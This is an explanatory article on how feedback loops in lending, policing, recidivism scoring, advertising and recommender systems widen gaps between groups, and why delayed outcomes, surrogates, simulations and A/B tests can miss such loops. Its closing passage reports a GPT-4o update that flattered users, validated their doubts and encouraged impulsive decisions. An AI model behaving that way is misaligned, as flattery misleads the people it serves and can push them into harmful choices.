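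Liu and colleagues define a group's harm threshold as the lending rate at which its average score change is zero. A bank that maximises profit never exceeds this threshold if every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score, but a fairness rule can make it do so. A rule of equal selection rates, for example, requires the bank to use the same lending rate for both groups. If the disadvantaged group is a small share of the population, that rate will be close to the one the bank prefers for the larger group, and the smaller group's average score will fall if the rate is above its harm threshold. If the disadvantaged group is a larger share, the compromise rate may be one that raises its average score.

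Another common rule, equal opportunity, requires the bank to lend to the same share of the people who would repay in each group. Liu and colleagues prove that this rule can also help or harm the disadvantaged group. It can even reduce lending to that group if the bank was already lending to a larger share of the people who would repay there than in the other group.

The researchers applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Under the costs described above, equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When they assumed that a default cost the bank ten times the profit on a repaid loan, none of the rules lowered it. The score distributions and repayment rates are real, but the bank's costs and the score changes of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and no bank applied these rules.

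A group's average score can rise without narrowing the gap, because the other group's average may rise faster. The model assumes that a refusal leaves a score unchanged, so the harm from wrongful refusals appears only as a growing difference between the groups. The paper models only one round of lending, since economic conditions might outweigh the effect of lending over longer periods. It covers how output affects treatment and how treatment affects records, but not how the new scores would affect the bank's next decision.

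Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender able to predict the effects of its loans could aim directly at improving scores, subject to a limit on lost profit. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, developed an algorithm with a related goal. The user sets a tolerance, such as 5%, and the algorithm keeps the chance of returning a model with an unfair long-term impact below it. Gohar and colleagues note that such methods estimate the impact from outcomes that have already occurred, so they need data on the effects of earlier decisions.

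### Equal groups that stay apart

A gap can also persist without growing, even when the groups have the same abilities and face the same rule. *Unintended Selection* (Raab and Liu, 2021) models a bank serving several isolated communities that differ only in size and in how many of their members are qualified, meaning that they would repay a loan. The bank sets one credit score cutoff for everyone, the best possible one for its purposes. People then decide whether to become qualified by imitating successful members of their own community.

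If *s* is the share of a community that is qualified, the next round's share is:

*s* × W₁ / (W₁*s* + W₀(1 − *s*))

W₁ and W₀ measure how well people fare under the current cutoff, W₁ for qualified people and W₀ for unqualified people. Both are the same in every community, so each round multiplies the *odds* of being qualified, *s* / (1 − *s*), by W₁/W₀ everywhere. The ratio between two communities' odds therefore never changes. If one community starts at 30% qualified and another at 50%, the first will have reached 50% by the time the second reaches 70%, and the gap will still be 20 points.

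The process can stop there. As more people become qualified, the bank lowers its cutoff, which also lets in more unqualified applicants and reduces the advantage of being qualified. Once W₁ equals W₀, nobody has a reason to change, and the gap lasts indefinitely. It would close only if nearly everyone became qualified or nearly everyone became unqualified. This result depends heavily on the communities being isolated from each other. If people could imitate successful neighbours in other communities, the rates would converge.

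In simulation, Raab and Liu removed the gap with a policy that adjusts how it treats each group according to the gap that remains. The bank must then give up its group-blind rule and, for a time, accept unequal error rates. Giving each group its own best rule may not be enough. In a related model that Microsoft Research described in 2020, separate rules could keep a group's qualification rate low when a joint rule would have raised it. Subsidising the cost of becoming qualified raised the disadvantaged group's rate in every version of that model.

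### Models trained on other models' output

The loops so far run through patrols, loans and people's choices. A shorter loop forms when developers train a new model on an older model's output. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested this in *Fairness Feedback Loops* with chains of image classifiers. In each chain, the first classifier learned from a reference model's labels, and every later one learned from its predecessor's. The researchers used pictures of digits, coloured to create two artificial groups, and photographs of faces.

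Over 40 generations, accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15%. On the harder of the two digit collections, the gaps between groups in selection rates and error rates each grew by about 20 points. On one collection of faces, accuracy fell from 57% to the level of guessing within 10 generations. An evaluator who treated the previous model's labels as correct would have missed the changes on the digits, because each classifier agreed almost perfectly with its predecessor and the gap in error rates appeared to be zero.

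The damage happened faster when the images were also synthetic. Each image generator was trained on its predecessor's pictures, and the classifiers were trained on the generated pictures. For the face collections, these pictures became useless as training data within five generations, and the starting data poorly predicted which groups would lose out. In one collection, the smaller group disappeared from the pictures entirely. In another, which started out balanced by race and gender, the pictures deteriorated but the groups stayed balanced.

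These loops were complete, but only in a laboratory, and the worst results came from training on only model output. Mixing in an equal amount of real data greatly slowed the decline. Choosing training examples to represent groups and labels more evenly also reduced unfairness in most of the collections, but not in the one with seven racial groups, where the generator had not produced enough pictures of six of them. Evidence for the same loop outside the laboratory is still partial, since the 2026 hiring experiments with biased language models covered only its first part.

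### When a loop corrects itself

Fresh data from outside the loop can keep *m* below 1. Suppose each model exaggerates the gap in its training data by 20%. If each model trains only on its predecessor's output, the gap is multiplied by 1.2 each round. If half the training data instead come from a source with a constant 5-point gap, *m* falls to 0.6, because only the other half passes through the loop. The outside half adds 3 points each round, so the gap settles at 7.5 points instead of growing without limit. In this example, any share of outside data above about 17% prevents runaway growth. Wyllie and colleagues cite a more general result by Taori and Hashimoto, who derived an upper bound on how far bias can grow. The bound depends on the share of model-generated labels and on whether the model faithfully reproduces the proportions in its data.

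The decision maker can also collect such data deliberately. In the urn model with equal crime rates, an officer who chose an area at random each day would eventually learn that the rates were equal, whatever the old records showed. The drawback is that some patrols would go to areas with less predicted crime.

A loop may correct itself if the treatment reduces the outcome that the system predicts. In the Los Angeles trial, patrols that followed the algorithm's maps reduced crime by 7.4% at the average amount of patrol time, although the estimate was too imprecise to establish that they did better than the analysts' patrols, which reduced it by 3.5%. Fewer burglaries mean fewer reports, which lowers the forecast for that area and sends the next patrol elsewhere. But the same patrol may find drug offences that nobody would have reported. It could therefore weaken a loop in burglary forecasts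 while strengthening one in drug forecasts, and the net effect depends on whether police presence prevents more recorded crime than it uncovers.

A feedback loop can stabilise at the wrong value. Ensign and colleagues' correction makes patrols match the true crime rates only if officers and residents record crime equally well everywhere. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used crimes reported by victims, with no feedback from patrols. Districts where victims were less likely to report crimes got fewer predicted hotspots than their actual crime warranted. Using such reports would stabilise a patrol loop, but at a level that gives those districts too little protection.

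## How long does it take before the data can show the effect?

A loop that widens a gap by a point or two each round does not show up in the data until the outcomes of those rounds are on record. For a recidivism score, that can take years. The wait has five parts:

1. The decision takes effect: a prisoner serves the sentence and leaves, or a user sees an ad.
2. The outcome occurs: the person reoffends, or the user buys something.
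3. The outcome window closes, and the people without the outcome count as a "no".
4. Someone compiles the records.
5. Developers retrain the model, and the changed data can alter its outputs.

Most outcomes occur before the window closes, so the total wait is roughly the sum of the other four parts. Some of that wait occurs because losing a job takes time to change someone's life. The rest is measurement lag, and better record-keeping shortens only that lag.

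### Two timelines

Official statistics in England and Wales follow people for one year after they leave custody or receive a non-custodial conviction or caution. They count a new offence committed in that year if it leads to a conviction or caution within a further six months. The *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026) covers about 87,000 people who entered the group in those three months. The 18 months ended in March 2026 for the last of them, and the Ministry of Justice published the results on 30 July 2026, 22 months after that person entered the group.

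US federal prisons use a longer window. Under the First Step Act of 2018, they assess prisoners with a risk tool called PATTERN, which affects how much time people can earn towards early release. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019. It counted new arrests and returns to federal custody over three years, so follow-up ended in September 2022. The report came out in August 2024, almost five years after the last release.

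The study could not show how the tool had affected anyone. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism*, prisons began using PATTERN 1.2 in January 2020, after everyone in the study had left, so the researchers calculated their scores retrospectively. Version 1.3 followed in April 2022, and the first full fiscal year of releases after that ended in September 2023. Three-year outcomes for those people were not complete until September 2026.

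The Department of Justice's duty to report on the Act expired in 2025. *Federal Prisons*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the department had not met all the requirements because too little time had passed to measure outcomes such as recidivism rates. It recommends that Congress consider extending the duty to report.

Online advertising is much faster. Clicks can follow within seconds, while conversions (purchases or other actions that the advertiser wants) take longer. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) analyses a public dataset from the advertising company Criteo, in which most conversions came within a day of the user first seeing the ad and the rest were spread over 12 days. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the video app Kwai that allows 30 days for a conversion and updates its model every hour.

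| | Reoffending, England and Wales | Rearrest, US federal prisons | Conversions, Kwai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision takes effect | after any time in prison | after the time in prison | almost at once |
| Outcome window | 12 months, plus 6 for the courts | 3 years | 30 days |
| Compiling the records | 4 months | 23 months | 25 minutes |
| Updating the model | (statistics only) | 27 months between versions | every hour |

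At one update an hour, Kwai trains 720 versions of its model before the window for a single click closes. A feedback loop could therefore go through hundreds of rounds before all the outcomes of the first round are known.

People's habits can also change slowly even when data arrive quickly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms. It describes an experiment at the radio service Pandora that varied the number of ads, in which the effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. When a social media platform changes how it ranks content, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size.

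### Why early figures mislead

An impatient analyst could use whatever outcomes have arrived so far. Suppose 100 people were assessed two years ago, and 36 of them have reoffended. Another 100 were assessed one year ago, and 25 of them have reoffended so far. There are three ways to estimate the two-year rate:

- Counting everyone gives 61 out of 200, or 30.5%, which is too low because some of the recent group will still reoffend.
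- Leaving out only the 75 recent people who have not reoffended gives 61 out of 125, or 48.8%, which is too high.
- Leaving out the whole recent group gives the correct 36%, but the estimate is a year older.

The first mistake is common in advertising. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) explains that a click whose conversion has not yet arrived enters the training data as a failure. The second occurred in the best-known dataset in the field. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports that ProPublica applied its two-year cutoff to people who had not reoffended but not to people who had, which raised the two-year recidivism rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%.

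Early figures can also get the difference between groups wrong, because groups differ in *when* they reoffend. The *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period* tracked people in England and Wales who entered the statistics in 2016/17. Overall, 14.0% had reoffended after three months, 29.4% after one year, 38.6% after two and 53.2% after seven. The adults whose original offence was robbery or fraud had very different curves:

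| Original offence | 3 months | 1 year | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 9.9% | 30.7% | 72.6% |
| Fraud | 8.5% | 19.6% | 37.5% |
| Gap | 1.4 points | 11.1 points | 35.1 points |

A study that stopped at three months would have found almost no difference between the two groups. Short follow-up periods also over-represent prolific offenders, and their results depend heavily on how quickly the police and courts work.

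Harsher sentences also delay the evidence about their own effect, because follow-up starts when a person leaves prison. If a court starts using a risk score this year, the first outcomes will come from people with short sentences or none, who are not typical. In the same analysis, 66.9% of adults with prison sentences of up to six months reoffended within a year of release, compared with 8.9% of those with sentences above ten years.

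Even data on which group people belong to can arrive late. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied* (2025) found that demographic records were late for nearly three in four patients in a US health dataset. The delays were more common for some racial groups than others, so an audit using the records available at the time could misjudge the disparity between groups.

### Correcting for conversions that have not arrived

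Advertisers can't wait 30 days to learn from a click, so researchers have developed delayed-feedback models. These rest on a simple relationship that Li and colleagues state for each kind of click:

conversion rate so far = final conversion rate × share of conversions that have already arrived

Suppose two groups of users both have a final conversion rate of 10%. In the first group, 80% of the conversions arrive within a day, and in the second only 50%. After one day, their rates are 8% and 5%. The early data cannot show whether the second group buys less or just buys later. If a model treats 5% as final, the platform could show the second group fewer of these ads, and the measurement lag would create a real difference in treatment.

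Li and colleagues estimate the final conversion rate and the conversion delays from different events. They update the rate estimate using recent clicks, observed for a short fixed period. Conversions that arrive later, up to 30 days after the click, update only the delay estimate. After a surge in traffic, most conversions come from recent clicks, so a plain average would underestimate the delays. The method corrects for this by calculating how many conversions to expect from the clicks at each earlier time. In a live test, it raised the predicted number of conversions from 96.1% of the actual number to 99.0%.

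This is a good result for overall accuracy, but it doesn't show that the correction works equally well for each group. The method estimates one pattern of delays for each category of ads and users. If the two groups in the example fall into the same category and produce equal numbers of conversions, the method estimates that 65% of conversions in both groups arrive within a day. The corrected rates are then 12.3% and 7.7%, although both should be 10%. The method also assumes that delays within a category stay stable, which may not hold if the system changes who sees the ads.

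### Surrogate outcomes

A surrogate is an early outcome that stands in for a later one, as tumour size does for survival in cancer trials. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early outcomes into one prediction of the late outcome. They first use older records of both to learn how the early outcomes predict the late one. They then measure how a new programme changes the early outcomes, ideally in a randomised experiment, and convert that change into a predicted long-term effect.

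"The Surrogate Index" tested whether short-term outcomes can be used to estimate long-term effects, using nine years of results from a job training programme in California. Outcomes from the first six quarters were enough to estimate the effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35% smaller than with the full data.

The method depends on an assumption called surrogacy: among people with the same early outcomes and the same background, the treatment tells you nothing more about the late outcome. In symbols, where Y is the late outcome, S the early outcomes, X the background and W the treatment:

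E[Y | S, X, W = 1] = E[Y | S, X, W = 0]

A second assumption, comparability, requires that the early outcomes predict the late one the same way in the old records as in the new setting. Athey and colleagues point out that the method's two datasets are not enough to test either assumption, because neither dataset contains both the treatment and the late outcome. They suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in earlier studies.

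A feedback loop can break both assumptions. Suppose that, in the old records, 40% of people who are jobless six months after release reoffend within three years, compared with 20% of people who have work. A new risk tool leads to harsher treatment, which raises joblessness from 50% to 55%. The surrogate predicts that reoffending will rise from 30% to 31%.

Suppose the tool also uses employment as an input. Jobless people then get higher scores and harsh treatment more often, and their reoffending rate rises to 50%. The true overall rate becomes 36.5%, so the surrogate misses 5.5 of the 6.5 points. Comparability fails because the loop changed the effect of joblessness on reoffending. Surrogacy would fail if a high score stayed on file and led to detention years later, whether or not the person had found work by six months.

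Sigerson and colleagues describe the second failure as a general problem. A permanent change to a service keeps affecting people after the experiment has ended, so its early effects cannot account for the whole long-term effect. They also warn that surrogates go out of date, and that a team can raise an early measure in ways that break its connection to the late one, for example by sending users a notification every seven days to increase activity on day seven.

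Surrogates often work well enough for a company's own decisions. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But when Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month and lower after two years. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls such a reversal the surrogate paradox and shows that it can also arise when something unmeasured affects both the early and the late outcome. The evidence from platforms mostly concerns average effects on all users, and a surrogate could be accurate on average but still miss a growing gap between two groups.

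### How many cases are needed

Once the outcomes arrive, a large gap is easy to find. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed ProPublica's COMPAS data in the order a live monitor would have received them. The monitor had to wait two years for the first outcomes, then detected a gap in error rates in less than a month.

Detecting that a gap has *grown* is much harder. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the formula for a gap in a single period, which involves two rates. Growth in a gap involves four, one for each group in each period, and each has its own sampling error. With equal numbers in all four, the formula becomes:

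n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [sum of p(1 − p) over the four rates] / (growth in the gap)²

Here n is the number of people per group in each period, and p is the reoffending rate. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting growth of the stated size. If the gap grows from 5 points to 7 and all four rates are near 35%:

n = 7.84 × (4 × 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.02² ≈ 17,800

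That is about 71,000 people in total. Detecting the original 5-point gap would take about 1,400 people per group. Detecting growth in that gap takes 12.5 times as many per group because the growth is smaller than the gap and measuring it requires estimating twice as many rates.

A county with 3,000 cases per group a year would need about six years of cases for each period. With a two-year outcome window, the comparison would take fourteen years in total. If the county compared just one year with another, it would have about a 21% chance of detecting the 2-point growth in the gap. The estimate would have to exceed 3.4 points to be statistically significant, so any growth the county detected would look much larger than it really was. For the one-year comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting growth, the gap would have to grow by 4.9 points, almost doubling.

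The county could detect the effect more easily if the gap keeps growing by 2 points a year. Between the first year and the fourth, the gap would grow by 6 points, which takes only about 2,000 people per group to detect. The county could then have an answer after six years, including the outcome window. But if the gap soon levels off, the change would never be that large.

Measuring error rates requires even larger samples. A false positive rate is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, about 65% of the group in this example. If the false positive rate were also near 35%, the requirement would rise from 17,800 people per group to about 27,000. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), which audits medical risk models, a test with 8,000 patients per group had a 73% chance of detecting a 5-point gap in error rates in a single period. None of the patient groups in its benchmark was that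 large.

### What else happens during the wait

A larger sample does not help if something other than the model has changed the outcomes. In England and Wales, the overall reoffending rate rose by 1.9 percentage points in a year, to 29.9% for the July to September 2024 group. During the same period, the government introduced early release schemes, reduced probation contact and changed the rules for returning people to prison. The courts also had a backlog, which pushes some convictions past the end of the measurement window and lowers the recorded rate. The *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the individual changes.

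Comparing the gap between groups over time removes any change that moves both groups' rates by the same number of points, but few changes do that. The reoffending rate of adults leaving custody fell from 44.0% to 40.6% in a single quarter, mainly because an early release policy had released more people with longer sentences, who tend to reoffend less. If one group has more people serving long sentences, the same policy will change the gap even if the risk score has no effect.

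People also leave the data, and the loop itself may drive them out. In the invented court example, harsher treatment raised group A's reoffending rate to 41%, while group B's stayed at 30%. Suppose some people in group A lose their homes and move away, so that a tenth of the group's reoffenders are arrested outside the county. The county's records then show a rate of about 37% for group A, and the gap appears to be 7 points instead of 11.

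Real data have similar gaps. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) found that 62% of released prisoners were arrested again within three years and 71% within five. LexBlog's *BJS releases notable new recidivism data for 2012 released state prisons* (2021) reports that 11% of the prisoners in that study had an arrest outside the state that released them, which a state using only its own records would miss. The federal study of PATTERN left out people who had died within three years. A short experiment on an online platform likewise misses users who don't visit while it runs, including those whom an earlier version of the system drove away.

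A successful launch usually removes the comparison group. Kwai tested its new model on 10% of traffic for eight days, waited for the 30-day windows to close, and then gave the model to everyone. Federal prisons began assessing everyone in their custody with PATTERN. Once the model covers everyone, an analyst can compare the present only with the past or with another place, and both may differ for reasons unrelated to the model. A holdout set up before the launch would preserve a comparison group. Switching the system off later would not quickly restore one, because the people it had already affected would keep their criminal records and might still be out of work.

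## Can simulations or live A/B tests find a loop early?

Developers who can't wait years for outcomes can simulate the system before launch, or release it to a random share of users and compare them with the rest. Either way, they need some idea of what to look for, and a causal-loop diagram is the simplest way to write that down.

### Drawing the loop

A causal-loop diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows. Lam, in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, explains the notation. A plus sign on an arrow means that the two variables move in the same direction, a minus sign means that they move in opposite directions, and a pair of short strokes marks a delay. An even number of minus signs makes a loop reinforcing, and an odd number makes it balancing. The recidivism loop has two:

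risk score →(+) length of sentence →(−) employment →(−) next risk score

It is therefore reinforcing. The hospital readmission loop has only one minus sign, so it is balancing.

Lam diagrams two equally capable groups competing for the same resources, such as loans or jobs. Whichever group gets more at the start becomes more successful, and its better record then justifies giving it more again. Lam also adds balancing loops, because success eventually runs into limits. The diagram can't support his conclusion that a rule that ignores group membership leaves no disparity in the long run. Its arrows show the sign of each effect but not its size, so he has to assume that the loops widening the gap and the loops narrowing it cancel out. Similarly, a reinforcing loop that fades (*m* = 0.5 in the earlier recursion) looks the same in a diagram as one that keeps growing (*m* = 2.2). A diagram is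 useful for listing the loops worth checking, but finding out which ones matter requires numbers.

### Adding numbers

In 2020, Google released a toolkit for simulating these loops. Srinivasan (2020) describes its basic cycle in *ML-fairness-gym*. An agent, such as a bank, observes some applicants and decides who gets a loan. The simulated environment then determines who repays, updates the credit scores and supplies the next applicants.

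Liu and colleagues modelled one round of lending, and Google's researchers extended their model to 100 steps. They compared a bank that maximised profit with one that also had to follow the equal opportunity rule. The second bank sometimes lent to members of the disadvantaged group whom the first would have refused. As a result, the gap in credit scores between the groups widened, but the disadvantaged group received significantly more loans. Whether that group was better off depends on whether one cares more about scores or loans, and a simulation can't settle that question.

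In the same runs, the second bank treated creditworthy applicants equally at every step but not over the whole simulation. Suppose a bank approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in both groups one year and 40% the next. One group has 800 such applicants in the first year and 200 in the second, while the other has 200 and then 800. Over the two years, the bank approves 72% of the first group and 48% of the second, but an auditor who looked at each year separately would find no gap.

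### How FairSense works

A single simulation covers only one set of assumptions. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, built a tool that runs many sets and estimates which assumptions make the most difference. Some of its settings are design choices, such as the type of model or the cutoff for a loan. Others describe the outside world and are uncertain, such as how many points a default takes off a credit score. The model of the outside world has three parts:

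- **A dataset** represents the population, for example the credit scores of all potential applicants.
- **A shift function** changes those people after each decision. It is random, so a refused applicant's score might fall by a lot or a little.
- **A projection function** determines what the system observes next, such as which crimes the police discover.

In each round, the system makes its decisions, the shift function changes the population, and the projection function supplies new data. The developer can also retrain the model on those data. The same settings can produce different histories by chance, so FairSense repeats each simulation many times, which is known as the Monte Carlo method. It stops when the average result is stable:

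1.96 × standard deviation / (mean × √number of runs) < 0.05

The margin of error has to be below 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean, 16 runs are enough, but if it is half the mean, the tool needs 385 runs.

FairSense then calculates how much unfairness has grown in each history. Suppose the gap between two groups is 2, 4, 9 and 5 points in successive rounds. The *maximum increase* is 9 − 2 = 7 points. The *average increase* is the mean gap minus the initial one, or 5 − 2 = 3 points. Both measures count only growth, so a system whose gap stays at 20 points from the start gets a perfect score of zero.

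The last step is a sensitivity analysis, which uses a regression to estimate how much of the variation in long-term unfairness each setting explains, alone and in combination with each other setting. Running every combination can take a long time, so the tool can pick a smaller selection that still includes every pair of values from any two settings. For example, ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but 12 are enough to cover all the pairs.

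She and colleagues tried the tool on three systems:

| | Lending | Opioid risk scores | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of settings | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Simulated histories | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
| Unfairness measured | gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants | gap in average risk score between men and women | uneven allocation of police between districts |
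| Average change | up by 3.2% | from 0.25% to 2.86% | from 0.74% to 21.5% |
| Most influential setting | the bank's lending rule | the type of prediction model | share of crimes discovered outside hotspots |
| Variation it explains | 77% | 97% | 69% |

In the lending study, the gap in approval rates grew less under a profit-maximising bank than under one that followed the equal opportunity rule. This doesn't make the profit-maximising bank fairer overall, because the measure doesn't include the initial gap.

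The opioid scores imitate a system that US doctors consult before prescribing painkillers. A patient who gets too little medicine may visit more doctors, which can raise the next score. Uncertainty about this behaviour had very little effect on the simulation's results. Nearly all the variation came from the developer's choice between two standard types of model, and one of them, XGBoost, greatly increased the gap between men and women.

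### Does a simulator only return its assumptions?

People in a simulation react exactly as the programmer decided they would, so a simulator can't provide independent evidence that a loop exists. Two lending simulators, for example, make different assumptions about defaults. In FairSense, as in Liu and colleagues' model, a default lowers the borrower's credit score, so generous lending can harm a group. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves a defaulter's wealth unchanged. Nobody in that simulator can lose wealth by getting a loan, which makes it much less surprising that the most equal results came from lenders that served nearly everyone.

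*Simulating Eutopia*, unlike most earlier models, assumes that people apply less often after their group has been refused repeatedly. Under an equal opportunity rule, 15 to 26% of each group never received a loan, and women gradually stopped applying, which left the lender with less data on them. This loop is plausible, but its strength depends on the assumed response to refusals.

She and colleagues cite agreement with earlier work, including the urn model of policing, as support for their results. However, they based their simulated environments on the same line of research, so this agreement is only weak confirmation. In the policing study, simulated officers discovered 80 to 100% of crimes around predicted hotspots and 20 to 50% elsewhere. No setting made these rates equal, so every simulated city had the unequal discovery that drives the loop.

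Palit and colleagues reply that the simulation doesn't need to predict the future accurately, because its purpose is to show which uncertainties deserve attention. This is a good reply, but a limited one. A police department that saw these results would know to find out how much crime its officers miss outside the hotspots, perhaps by comparing its records with a survey of victims. Palit and colleagues add that the obvious alternative, deploying lending rules that one expects to fail, is unethical and incompatible with fair-lending law.

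The ranking also depends on the analyst's choices. If a setting has a linear effect, halving the range of values tested cuts the variance it causes to a quarter. An assumption that isn't in the model doesn't get ranked at all. The lending study in *FairSense*, for instance, did not vary whether refused applicants would stop applying. *FairSense* suggests comparing the simulated environment with real data after launch and correcting it. This would help with both problems but lose some of the advantage of finding a loop before launch.

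### Why short tests miss slow loops

An A/B test uses people's actual behaviour instead of assumptions about it. A company randomly assigns some users to a new version of its system and the rest to the old one, then compares the two groups, called arms. Because the assignment is random, the company can usually attribute a difference larger than chance would produce to the new version.

Live A/B tests are often too short to reveal a loop. According to Sigerson and colleagues, typical tests on online platforms last between three days and three months, and a survey of 13 organisations found that most lasted two weeks or less. Suppose a platform retrains its model every week, and each round increases a 5-point gap between two groups by 3%. The gap would be 5.3 points after a two-week test and 23 points after a year. If the rates are near 35%, detecting the extra 0.3 points would take almost 800,000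 people per group in each arm. If the company doesn't retrain either model during the test, a loop that works through retraining can't appear, however many people take part.

Early results can also point in the wrong direction. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it considered "trashy" or tabloid-like. After three weeks, people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months they were watching more than users without the change. Industry experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues thought such reversals were rare, and Microsoft reported that it could not find any experiment with a statistically significant reversal. But even without a reversal, the early effect of an unfair loop can be too small to notice. A permanent holdout would allow more time for the effect to appear, but it would not fix a second problem if its data still went into the shared training set.

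### When the two arms share training data

Many platforms retrain their models on data from all users, including those in both arms of an A/B test. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that tests a formula favouring long videos. Users in the new arm watch more long videos, and retraining on their data changes the predictions for everyone, so the old arm no longer shows what would have happened without the new formula. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias".

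This bias can hide a feedback loop almost completely. Imagine that a new model increases the gap in its training data by 20% each round, while the old one reproduces the gap unchanged. The gap starts at 5 points, and half the users get each model. In the test, both models learn from the average of the two arms:

| Round | Gap if everyone had the new model | Gap if everyone had the old model | Gap in the test's new arm | Gap in the test's old arm | True difference | Measured difference |
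|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 12.4 | 5.0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 1.5 |

By round 10, the true difference is 26 points, but the test shows only about 2. Data from the old arm weaken the loop in the new arm, while data from the new arm spread the growing gap to the old arm. If only a tenth of users had the new model, the test would show about 1 point, so a cautious rollout makes this kind of loop even harder to detect.

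Brennan and colleagues found evidence of the same process on a large working platform. Their test assigned whole countries to either the old or the new version, and the new version showed people more recently published content. Engagement with such content also rose in countries that kept the old version, and it rose more where people's tastes overlapped with those in the new-version countries. This suggests a loop in which recommendations changed behaviour and the resulting data changed later recommendations. However, the evidence is correlational, and countries with similar tastes might have followed the same trends anyway. The study also didn't examine unfairness between groups.

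### Ways to repair the test

The most direct fix is to train each arm's model only on data from its own users. Another is cluster randomisation, which assigns similar users to the same arm so that most of what a model learns about them comes from people using the same version. The test that assigned whole countries to arms was a rough example of cluster randomisation.

A small calculation with Brennan and colleagues' formulas shows how these designs compare. Suppose the new algorithm by itself is worth 10 points to each user and the old one 8. If one algorithm serves everyone, the data it generates improve recommendations by another 4 points for the new algorithm or 2 for the old one. Half the users get each algorithm, and in the clustered test, three quarters of the learning happens within clusters.

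| Design | New algorithm | Old algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm serves everyone (the truth) | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Ordinary test with shared data | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Separate data for each arm | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Clustered users | 13.75 | 10.25 | 3.5 |

Separating the algorithms' data doesn't give the right answer here because each algorithm learns from only half as many users. Clustering does better in this example, but it makes the estimates less precise and depends on finding groups of users who have little influence on other groups' recommendations. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, clustering removed the least bias of the designs they tried. The most effective design in their main comparison divided the content as well as the users, so that each arm had its own catalogue.

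Si proposes weighting instead. Both models train on all the data, with more weight on the records that their own arm is likely to produce. Suppose the two arms are the same size and 60% of the records for a certain kind of video come from the new arm. Those records get a weight of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 when the new model trains and 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 when the old one does. In simulations of the video platform, training on shared data without weights biased the estimated effect on the proportion of short videos by 1.8 percentage points, and weighting reduced the bias to 0.2 points. Training each model only on its own arm's data reduced the bias almost as much when the arms were equal, but the estimates varied much more. When only 20% of users had the new version, separate data produced slightly more bias than shared data.

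These repairs also cause false alarms. Si simulated tests in which both arms used the same algorithm, so any difference was due to chance. A standard significance test for the proportion of short videos should give a false positive in about 5% of such cases, but the rate was 94% with separate data and 45% with weighting. Two models that learn from different data diverge, and the usual formula for the margin of error doesn't account for that. An auditor using this test to look for unfair loops would report many that don't exist.

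Even if a company only needs to know which version is better, an A/B test can give the wrong answer when both versions learn from shared data, as Li, Wang and Wang (2025) show mathematically in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. An algorithm that always recommends whatever has done best so far may never discover better options. In a shared test, it learns about them from the other arm's data, so it can look better during the test and then perform badly once it serves everyone. The same could happen with a hiring or lending model that never accepts unfamiliar applicants, as long as the other arm does. The paper suggests checking whether overall results get worse as more users move to the apparent winner. If they do, the test has probably picked the wrong version.

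Companies could also measure the interference directly. *BAFF* (2026) describes a procedure for advertising auctions that trains a reference model on uncontaminated data, then compares it with models trained on mixed data. The procedure is kept to seven days to limit the risk to the business, so it can detect only interference that builds up within days.

### An update that passed its tests

A/B tests can miss even problems that appear quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had done well in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

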